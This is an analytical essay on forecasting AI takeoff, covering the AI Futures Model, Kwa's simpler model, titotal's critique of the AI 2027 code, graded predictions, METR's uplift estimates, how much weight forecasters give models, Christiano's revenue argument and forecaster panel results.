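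This parameter has little effect on how long takeoff lasts, because the AI Futures Model stops using the time-horizon trend once AI reaches Automated Coder. After that, the length of takeoff depends heavily on how quickly AI's research taste improves, which is why Jaffe and Sherburn's measurement changed the forecast so much.

Kwa's own model has eight parameters, and its median date for 99% automation of AI research is mid-2032. He varied each parameter in turn and found that only two mattered much, β and the gain in software efficiency needed to raise AI's share of research tasks from 50% to 73%. Setting β to 0.9 moves the median only to 2034. His range for the required efficiency gain runs from about 4.5-fold to 67-fold, and the median moves into 2036 only if the gain is above 37-fold. How much research depends on labour rather than computing hardly matters, because both are growing quickly.

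These results are steadier than those of the AI Futures Model partly because Kwa ruled out the extremes. His model never lets AI do all of the work and doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so growth can't be faster than exponential unless the inputs themselves grow that way. The AI Futures Model's 33 parameters can produce an intelligence explosion or a fizzle, depending on their values, but no values of Kwa's eight produce an explosion. His assumptions matter more for takeoff than any of his parameters, although the parameter count doesn't include them.

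A model with three parameters may be enough to forecast when takeoff starts. The AI Futures Project's August update includes one that extrapolates coding uplift. Kokotajlo's median values were an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 at Automated Coder, and five months for the gain (uplift minus 1) to double. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028. The group says this gives results similar to the full model's. The simple model works because coding uplift has a trend to extrapolate. Nobody has a trend for AI that has replaced every human researcher, so a takeoff modeller has to describe a mechanism, which takes more parameters.

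titotal objected that a model with six or more parameters is too complicated for 11 data points. This is a good objection to a curve fitted to those points. Most of the AI Futures Model's parameters are guesses, which nobody can overfit, but they create a different risk. A modeller with 33 guesses to make can reach a preferred answer by shading several of them slightly, without noticing. Readers can't detect this from the final distribution, so the full model is worth its complexity only where the extra parts change the answer and someone can defend their values.

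### What an outsider found in the code

titotal also read the roughly 300 lines of code behind the *AI 2027* timelines model. The write-up described fitting a curve that levels off to AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, to estimate when AI would match the best human. The forecasters had assumed that scores would level off at 2.0, a third above their estimate for the best human. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, it came out close to AI's score at the time, so AI would never have matched the best human.

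The simulation didn't use the fitted curve. Its dates came from the forecasters. Lifland's range was September 2025 to January 2031, while the fit gave early 2026 to early 2027. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the forecasters' dates in one of the write-up's tables.

The public had also seen a graph that did not come from the model. Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander had used versions of it to compare new AI systems with the forecast. After titotal complained, Lifland plotted simulation runs against the curve and agreed that it wasn't representative.

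Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and promised corrections, but they still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They first wrote that the critique would not move their median much, and later edited this to say it might. Six months later they released the AI Futures Model, which predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031 on median settings. The old model had predicted January 2027.

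About two of those five years came from weaker effects of AI on research before the superhuman coder. The old model ignored diminishing returns to software research and assumed too much uplift from AI before that point. It interpolated uplift on a logarithmic scale, so if uplift is 1.1 today and 5 at the superhuman coder, an AI halfway there would have an uplift of about 2.3. The new model gives lower values for these intermediate AIs. Half of the difference came from a bug in the old interpolation and half from the choice of method. The remaining three years came in roughly equal parts from new parameter estimates, slower growth in computing and staff, and counting the computing that experiments need.

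titotal examined only the timelines model, but some of the faults are relevant to takeoff models too:

| Fault in the *AI 2027* timelines model | Relevance to takeoff models |
|---|---|
| The time-horizon curve becomes infinite on a date fixed by two guesses | The time horizon drops out, but growth equations with r above 1 also become infinite on a fixed date |
| The code used typed-in dates in place of the RE-Bench fit | None |
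| It ignored diminishing returns to software research | Little, because the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast and later models allow for them |
| It interpolated uplift between two guesses | Direct, because the takeoff forecast also interpolates, for example from 5 to 25 |
| The write-up and the code disagreed | Direct, because the takeoff code used two values of r, and neither was the published one |
| It guessed the time needed to reach AI that doesn't exist yet | Greater than for timelines, because the takeoff forecast includes a guess of 95 human-only years for the last step |

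The time-horizon curve deserves the most attention because its mathematics is the same as in a fast takeoff. In the old model, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. As titotal pointed out, the starting time horizon could be a nanosecond and the forecast would barely change. In a takeoff model with a constant b below 1, the time to infinity similarly depends only on b and the length of the first doubling. A forecaster could move superintelligence from five doublings away to fifty and add only a few months, which is a reason to be suspicious of any forecast that depends on the steep end of the curve.

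### Scoring the early predictions

Kokotajlo and Lifland made many specific predictions in *AI 2027* so that people could check them. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each prediction a pace, which is 1 if reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

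The overall result was about 65% of the predicted pace. The group averaged the predictions within categories and then across them, because seven of the 15 were about computing and it didn't want computing to count for so much. A direct average gave 75%. By August the estimate had risen to between 70 and 90%. Some of the rise may be because the group had removed older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025.

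Little of this tests the takeoff forecast. Revenue and benchmark scores in 2025 depended mostly on how quickly people and chips improved AI, while the length of takeoff depends on how well AI improves itself. The group nevertheless used the 65% figure to stretch the scenario's takeoff, which then ran from late 2027 to mid-2029. The growth equation doesn't imply that a slower approach makes takeoff proportionally slower. If the scenario was wrong only about how fast people were improving AI, r would be the same, but if it overestimated how much AI helps with research, takeoff could be slower by much more than the 65% figure suggests.

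Other scorecards have the same gap. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, forecast an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029. *Situational Awareness: A Two Year Scorecard* grades that forecast "Pending".

Uplift is the only graded quantity that belongs to the feedback loop, and its grade has swung widely. Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project found that uplift was moving at only 17% of the predicted pace. On the blog Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters attributed the low grade mostly to the group having revised its estimate of the level of uplift, and much less to uplift's growth. *AI 2027* came out before METR published the trial in which developers took longer with AI. The group told a reader that its estimate for late 2025 was therefore about where it had once placed early 2025.

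By November, AI's effect on the pace of progress at Anthropic looked five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, according to a calculation by Lifland and colleagues from METR's findings. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If software provides half of all progress, overall progress is about 1.45 times as fast, compared with the 1.7 times that Lifland and colleagues infer for Anthropic.

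This is the closest anyone has come to testing a takeoff model, because it compares a forecast of the loop's strength with a measurement. The AI Futures Model did badly. Less than three months earlier, it had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. The group had cut its estimates of early uplift when it fixed the old model's errors, and if METR is right, it cut them too far. Others were surprised too. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

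METR's estimate could be too high. METR would not be surprised if the pace of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times what it was before. If it were 1.3 times, and AI caused 80% of the increase, the speedup from AI would be 1.24 times, within Greenblatt's range. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the question because, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which one of its co-founders said could help competitors. Mowshowitz adds that the redactions cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which a takeoff modeller would probably want most.

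Lifland and colleagues kept their model but discarded the simulated runs that didn't match METR's estimate. In one version they kept runs in which AI sped up progress 1.7-fold in November, and in another they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May. This is a sensible way to update a forecast quickly, but the remaining runs were chosen to match METR's estimate, so their agreement with it is not evidence for the model. When so few runs reach a value, the ones that do often combine several extreme inputs, some of which may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss but call their analysis highly preliminary.

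Naam reaches the opposite conclusion from public data. He looked at the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside two companies. This length was about nine minutes at Google and, after he adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. The original *AI 2027* curve was more than 100 times too high. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

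Part of that gap arises because METR measures tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. Even divided by ten, the *AI 2027* curve is more than ten times too high. For a takeoff model, the slow growth of horizons on real work matters more than their level. If they grew half as fast as METR's on a logarithmic scale, Tadepalli's capability returns would fall from 3.45 to about 1.7, which is still above the threshold for acceleration.

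METR's estimate is closer to what a takeoff model needs because it measures the speed of progress itself. Naam's figures measure one of the causes of that speed, but his evidence is easier to check. Both could be right if AI speeds up research mainly by helping people with tasks it can't yet finish alone.

### Review from outside

Sarma and colleagues give a bleak account of AI forecasting in their literature review for RAND. No forecast of advanced AI has been resolved yet, so forecasters have no track record on this question. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 older predictions of when AI would arrive and found that expert predictions looked no different from non-expert ones, or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters who do well on short-term, well-defined questions may not do well on long-term, vague ones.

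Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) provides some evidence about the short questions by comparing forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI most. AI experts did better, and AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. But anyone who always predicts rapid progress will score well in a period of rapid progress, and company leaders benefit when others believe them, so this result doesn't make them the best guides to takeoff.

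The same group of forecasters can overestimate one measure of AI progress and underestimate another. AI Digest surveyed forecasts for 2025, partly to track whether events were following the *AI 2027* view, and the AI Futures Project helped analyse the results in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Respondents expected the score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Someone could be well calibrated on both questions and still know nothing about how long a takeoff would last.

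Sarma and colleagues also found that a single team or person typically builds each influential model, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or find coding errors. Two partial exceptions are titotal, who worked in spare time, and Kwa, who spent about two working days. Sarma and colleagues recommend making such work routine, with people paid to challenge the core assumptions and compare predictions with outcomes, as in climate and macroeconomic modelling. They want several kinds of institution to do it, so that it doesn't depend on one funder.

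Sarma and colleagues think forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but this will be hard to arrange. They warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Their own report has this problem on a small scale, since they thank Kokotajlo, whose forecasts they discuss, for feedback. METR is in a more awkward position because it can measure the feedback loop only if Anthropic's policy gives it access. A reviewer without these ties would be more independent but would see much less.

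Forecasts can also change the events they describe. Moore's Law began as an observation about chips and became a target the semiconductor industry planned around. Sarma and colleagues expect similar effects from AI forecasts, because optimistic ones attract money and talent and may prompt regulation. A forecast of a short takeoff could lead companies to race or governments to impose a pause. Lifland and colleagues called for a pause or slower development in the same post as their November forecast. If either happened, nobody could score the forecast, because it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

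### Whether the numbers help

Some critics think the modelling does more harm than good. titotal is fine with rough models as an exercise, but objects to people attaching them to a story, promoting them on podcasts and basing life decisions on them. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first weeks, and very few of them can have read the code. Another critic worried that readers would be convinced by pages of figures they felt unable to argue with. Lifland replied that he had similar worries about other people's models and had tried to be clear about the uncertainty in his own.

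A more basic complaint is that a model's structure determines its conclusion. If the modeller wrongly assumes that AI can keep improving software without new chips, careful ranges for the other inputs won't correct the error. One commenter argued that modellers would add more by testing such assumptions than by refining parameters. Another wanted the write-up to open with the most restrictive assumptions and the results of changing them.

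Lifland answered that the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast doesn't assume an explosion, since some of its runs last beyond 2100, and that readers who disagree with his inputs can enter their own. That is only a partial answer, because those runs depend on a company adding no chips for decades. The AI Futures Model is a better answer, because a reader who expects bottlenecks to prevent an explosion can represent that view in it. With Lifland's December 2025 settings, research taste alone produced no acceleration in most runs, and results ranged from takeoffs of a few months to explosions that died out until more computing power was added.

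His broader defence is that forecasts of AI matter, that some inputs can only come from judgment, and that publishing the judgments lets other people dispute them. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters wrote that "the alternative to modeling is vibes" and that using both is better than vibes alone. Recent history supports part of this, because other people could check the group's work in ways they couldn't check a hunch. titotal could find the faulty interpolation because the group had published its code, and the November miss was obvious because the group had put a probability on it.

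Intuition can still be more accurate than a model. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he intuitively expected the events of *AI 2027* to happen a year or two later than the scenario had them. He mostly set this aside in favour of the model, which gave even later dates, but METR's evidence has since moved him back towards his intuition. This is one case, and the model was partly his own, but it is some evidence against the claim that adding a model improves a forecast.

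A poor model can also be worse than none if it gives people confidence they would not otherwise have. One commenter cited *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that European politicians used to justify austerity until other researchers found a spreadsheet error. The risk is greatest when people repeat a single number without the assumptions behind it.

Another critic would keep the models but make their outputs less precise. This critic would have a forecaster who can't find a reason to prefer a median of 40 to one of 50 report the whole range. In a takeoff model where the first doubling takes six months, someone who can't choose between an r of 0.8 and an r of 1.2 would say that five doublings take between two and almost four years. That is more honest than a median of three, and it doesn't require giving up on equations. Reporting ranges would also make forecasts less striking,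 which may be one reason forecasters rarely do it.

titotal's own advice was to choose plans that hold up whatever AI does, and to avoid any that would go badly wrong if the forecast were mistaken. Lifland agreed with much of this but thought it hard to follow without some idea of how likely each possibility is. For takeoff he has a strong case. A safety programme that needs two years to produce results is useless in a six-month takeoff and valuable in a ten-year one, while an emergency plan built for six months could waste most of the time that a slower takeoff would give. Anyone dividing money between the two has already made a guess about how long takeoff will last.

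## How far a model should move a forecaster

Most people who read a takeoff model already have at least a rough idea of how long a takeoff would last. How far the model should move them depends on how much they trust it compared with whatever gave them that idea.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the step from Automated Coder to superintelligence will take under a year, and gives a takeoff model a quarter of the weight. If the model's output is 60%, the new forecast is

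0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 60% = 37.5%

If the output is 5%, the same sum gives 23.75%. The forecast moves a quarter of the way towards the output, so it stays between 22.5% and 47.5% whatever the output is. The same weight applies to every takeoff length. If the forecaster also gives 50% to a takeoff of under three years and the model gives 80%, that forecast becomes 57.5%.

Some forecasters average odds instead of probabilities. With the same weights, an output of 60% then moves the forecast to 37%, almost the same as averaging probabilities gives, but an output of 5% moves it to 20%. An output of exactly zero would move the forecast to zero, however little the forecaster trusted the model. Averaging probabilities is safer here because takeoff models do produce zeros. In Tadepalli's model, for example, the share of draws that explode runs from 0% to 85% depending on how fast AI efficiency is growing.

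### What earns a model more weight

A quarter is only an illustration. The weight can be treated as the probability that the model is a better guide than the forecaster's own judgment, and the forecaster can revise it as events come in. The AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance to the speedup that METR's findings implied for November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings. Suppose the forecaster's own view had given it 10%. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 1% for the model and 7.5% for the forecaster, so the model's share of the weight falls from 25% to about 12%. If the two probabilities had been reversed, it would have risen to about 45%. The lower weight applies to that version of the model, and the group has since reweighted its simulations. The miss also concerned the period before takeoff, so it is only indirect evidence about the later steps.

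A model deserves less weight if it is likely to be wrong in the same way as the forecaster. Under a standard formula for combining two estimates of the same quantity, if the model's errors have three times the variance of the forecaster's and the two sets of errors are uncorrelated, the best weight for the model is a quarter. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight drops to about 6%. At that weight, an output of 60% would move the 30% forecast to just under 32%, though the formula is for estimates of a quantity such as the length of takeoff and is only a rough guide for probabilities.

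Forecasters who fill a model with their own guesses will probably get back something close to their original forecast. Someone who finds a fast takeoff plausible, for example, will probably guess that AI's research taste improves quickly, and the model will then return a fast takeoff. Averaging that result with the original forecast counts the same opinion twice.

Putting one's own estimates into a model can still be a useful check on consistency. If someone's guesses about research taste and diminishing returns imply a 60% chance of a takeoff in under a year, but they intuitively put it at 30%, then at least one of the guesses, the equations or the intuition must be wrong, and they can look for the error. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that he wished more people would pick the parameter they thought his group had estimated most wrongly and write up why, which would add opinions the model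 doesn't already contain.

Agreement between methods needs the same discount. In August 2026, Kokotajlo was struck that his estimates of the date of Automated Coder from coding uplift, revenue and time horizons came out basically the same. He had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they implied, and he took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But all three sets of guesses were his and went through the same model, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement among three people with three different models would have been.

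The weight also depends on what else the forecaster has to go on. Kokotajlo had limited trust in the AI Futures Model, especially on takeoff, but trusted no other single method more. A forecaster whose 30% comes from an evening's reading should probably give a careful model more than a quarter of the weight, while one who has worked on the question for years might give it less.

Disputes about how to build the model can cancel the update. Suppose one takeoff model gives a 60% chance of an interval under a year, another gives 10%, and the forecaster can't choose between them. Their average is 35%, and giving it a quarter of the weight moves the forecast only from 30% to 31%. Refining either model's inputs would hardly change this, but a good reason to reject one of the models would. This fits Kokotajlo's view in December 2025 that such disputes mattered more at that stage than parameter values.

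### How the modellers' own forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project has revised its view of the interval several times since *AI 2027*, in both directions:

| Date | Change | Effect on the interval |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A new model, centred on research taste and with growing computing | The chance of a takeoff as fast as the *AI 2027* forecast's median falls from 50% to 38% |
| December 2025 | Lifland's own adjustment to the new model's output | Under one year rises from 26% to 30%, and under three years from 43% to 60% |
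| August 2026 | The model simulates training runs, since better methods help only after retraining | Somewhat slower, with fewer very fast takeoffs |
| August 2026 | Lifland raises his estimates of research taste after preliminary test results | Faster |
| October 2026 | Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured trend in taste into the model | The share of runs that accelerate through taste alone rises from 51% to 88% |

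With median inputs, doublings of uplift sped up in the old forecast but slowed down in the new model when taste alone drove them. Even so, this first change lowered the chance of a takeoff as fast as the old median, Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of roughly a year, by only 12 percentage points. Growth in computing keeps many runs from stalling, so the new model gives less probability than the old one to both very fast and very slow takeoffs.

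No single weight on the model can describe Lifland's adjustment. If he had simply averaged the model with another view, raising the chance of a takeoff in under three years from 43% to 60% would have required giving that view at least 30% of the weight, even if it treated such a takeoff as certain. Raising the chance of a very fast takeoff from 26% to 30% would have required only about 5%. He trusted the model's figure for very fast takeoffs much more than its slow tail because he knew what the model left out. It omitted AI's effect on chips and the wider economy, and he also thought that companies with vast amounts of AI labour would shift to research that needs more thinking and fewer experiments. He expected unknown mistakes in the model to point towards a slower takeoff, but he judged the reasons to expect a faster one to be stronger.

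He moved the start of the model's interval later and its end earlier. In January, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), his median date for Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, and his median for top-expert-dominating AI was a year and a half earlier. The gap between his two dates was therefore about three years shorter than the gap between the model's, though neither gap is the median length of the interval.

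The history gives Kokotajlo's claim about structure mixed support. In December 2025, the group wrote that better modelling had changed its forecasts for full coding automation more than new evidence had. But the new structure also exposed a parameter that had to be estimated, how fast AI's taste improves, and that estimate accounted for most of the slower takeoff. By October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn had measured something close to that parameter, and their figure seems to have affected the model more than the earlier change of structure did. So evidence about parameters now matters more than Kokotajlo expected, but only in a model built around taste. The same evidence would change a model like Tadepalli's much less.

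Lifland's timelines are the fullest record of how far models have moved one forecaster. In mid-2024, his median date for AI that matches top experts was 2035. In December 2024 he moved it to 2032, because early versions of the *AI 2027* timelines model gave earlier dates than he expected and AI had scored better than he had guessed on research engineering tasks. By April 2025 it was 2031. In July he moved it to 2033, after the group corrected errors in the model and METR found that AI had slowed developers down. In November he moved it to 2035 because of the first results from the new model. His median returned to its starting point partly because some of the movement came from errors in a model and later from correcting them.

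Lifland had allowed for such faults in his own forecast. In April 2025, his median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the model gave December 2028, and he later said he was glad of the margin. He also adjusted the December 2025 model's median for Automated Coder, from late 2030 to mid-2032. By his own later view, this adjustment went in the wrong direction. The AI Futures Project reported that both forecasters had moved their dates earlier by April 2026, and Lifland's new median of mid-2030 was earlier than even the model's unadjusted output. Allowing for unknown errors is sensible, but it's hard to know in advance whether the allowance should move a forecast earlier or later.

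In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median for such AI from 2027 to 2028 and gave a colleague's timelines model as the main reason. But he added that he was probably convinced by it because events such as a slowdown in pretraining had already shaped his intuitions. If this happens often, forecasters who appear to follow models may mostly be following the ones that support a change they were already inclined to make.

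### What revenue says about a sudden takeoff

Forecasters can also update on current evidence without a takeoff model. Christiano argued for this in 2023, in an online exchange with a researcher who expected a fast takeoff. On the gradual view, AI earns tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the sudden view, AI's yearly impact before then is smaller, but nobody has said by how much. Christiano assumed a range from $10 million, about what ten people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion, and treated each of its six tenfold steps as equally likely.

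Each step that revenue climbs without a takeoff uses up a sixth of the sudden view's probability. AI revenue was around $1 billion in 2023 by Christiano's estimate, two steps above the bottom, so a third of the probability had gone. The sudden view gave a two-thirds chance of getting that far without a takeoff. The gradual view made it practically certain, so the evidence favoured the gradual view by a factor of 3/2. The table applies the same calculation to someone who started out undecided:

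| Revenue reached without a takeoff | Sudden view's probability used up | Factor favouring the gradual view | Chance of a sudden takeoff, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 33% | 1.5 | 40% |
| $20 billion | 55% | 2.2 | 31% |
| $100 billion | 67% | 3 | 25% |
| $1 trillion | 83% | 6 | 14% |

Christiano expected revenue to reach $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner. By the end of 2025, frontier AI revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing roughly fourfold annually. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project assumed that the leading company's revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year. Those rates would put the total between $80 billion and $140 billion at the end of 2026, around the third row.

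The researcher on the other side denied having made any such prediction. He argued that believing in a fast takeoff implies nothing about how much money other kinds of AI will make first, just as the law of conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. He thought that large language models were not even early forms of the AI that would take off. Christiano replied that predicting a fast takeoff means predicting that weaker AI won't transform the world first, since otherwise the takeoff would be slow. He concluded that some level of revenue must count against a fast takeoff, and asked what that level was, and why, if it wasn't $100 billion.

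The researcher also thought AI revenue was always going to exceed the low end of the range. The translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year, and computers had been taking the cheapest part of that work for decades, so nobody sensible would have bet on AI revenue staying under $1 billion. This is a fair objection. If the range starts at $10 billion instead of $10 million, then reaching $100 billion uses up only a third of the probability, and an undecided person moves to 40% instead of 25%. If the range still starts at $10 million but the top is extended to $100 trillion, which Christiano was willing to do, the same person moves to 30%.

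Christiano conceded that evidence of this kind can't favour the sudden view before a takeoff happens, because each moment that passes without a sudden takeoff counts a little against the view that one will come at some unknown time. He didn't see this as a flaw in the reasoning, and it isn't one, but it means the evidence will keep counting against the sudden view until a sudden takeoff begins, if one ever does.

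Christiano's argument should move forecasters who expect AI to stay economically marginal until the last moment, but it should hardly move someone who expects superintelligence a year after Automated Coder. The *AI 2027* scenario slightly underestimated the leading AI company's revenue at the end of 2025, and its takeoff still lasted about a year. Christiano's gradual view also predicted rapidly growing revenue, so revenue alone can't distinguish the two. The researcher in the exchange defined a fast takeoff as one where less than two years pass between people widely knowing how to build general AI and growth exploding. On his view, that knowledge didn't exist yet, so revenue from language models could grow for years without affecting the length of that interval.

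### How other forecasters respond

Forecasters outside the field seem to change their estimates very little. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts, some worried about AI and some sceptical, to find out why people disagree about the danger. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If each side had given the other's estimate a quarter of the weight, the worried group would have ended at about 15% and the sceptics at about 5%. Neither group moved nearly that far, and Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, sum up the result of months of structured discussion as "little convergence".

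Koçak and her co-authors used language models to analyse the reasoning in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Opposing speakers disagreed about what would happen and what would cause it, but rarely about current facts. They stated 95% of their forecasts openly, but left about a third of their causal claims unstated. A takeoff model might help, because the modeller has to write causal claims down as equations. But it might also just give the two sides more claims to disagree about.

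The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's answers from summer 2025 with those from the following spring. Panelists rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer. The experts' average rose by 0.2 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39.

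The panel's dates are decades later than the AI Futures Project's. Assuming general AI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The results the institute highlights do not include a forecast of the time from general AI to superintelligence.

The panel's near-term forecasts have tended to be too low, which makes its steadiness less of a virtue. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the best AI at the end of the year to have an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR estimated 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from late 2025, the median expert predicted that AI would solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so soon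 after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, of which it solved five, so luck may have played some part. Still, forecasters who underestimate AI's progress over a few months should probably give more weight to a model with current inputs than they otherwise would. This applies more to when takeoff starts than to how long it lasts, because neither forecasters nor models have a track record on its length.

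Kokotajlo and Lifland published their own estimate alongside a combined one from four forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company. The four gave a median of 0.55 years for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, nearly twice the pair's 0.3 years.

The longest-running public forecast began in December 2021, when a user called casens, in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked how long superintelligence would take to follow the first "weakly general" AI. The question is on Metaculus, a website where people post forecasts and receive scores for them. The crowd's answers have been:

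| Date | Forecasters | Median | Middle half of the crowd's distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 283 | 42 months | 12 to 142 months |
| July 2025 | 320 | 30 months | 8 to 120 months |
| October 2026 | 357 | 28 months | 8 to 117 months |

Most of the change came between the first two dates. *AI 2027* appeared in that period, but so did several much better AI models, and the site doesn't show why forecasters changed their predictions. The median then shifted by less than two months in over a year, even though the AI Futures Project replaced its takeoff model in that time and revised the replacement. Better modelling of takeoff has had no obvious effect, at least on this crowd.

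The crowd's answers are also a bit odd together. Metaculus gives September 2027 as the median date for weakly general AI. Adding 28 months gives January 2030, ten months before the site's median date for the first fully general AI. This suggests that few people have worked through the whole sequence, though it isn't a strict contradiction, since medians don't add and different people answer each question. Forecasters have little reason to work through it, because the question is scheduled to resolve in 2200.

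None of this evidence tests whether takeoff models change forecasts. The institute's 22 participants argued about risk, and a crowd median that moves in the same months as a new model appears doesn't show that the model caused the move. A panel like the institute's could run the test cheaply. It would ask everyone for the chance of a takeoff under a year, then show a randomly chosen third of them a model with its real inputs and another third the same model with inputs altered to give a very different answer. It would then ask everyone again. If the second group moved as far towards its model's answer as the first group did, forecasters would be responding to the answer and not to the model itself. The organisers would have to tell the second group afterwards that the inputs had been altered.
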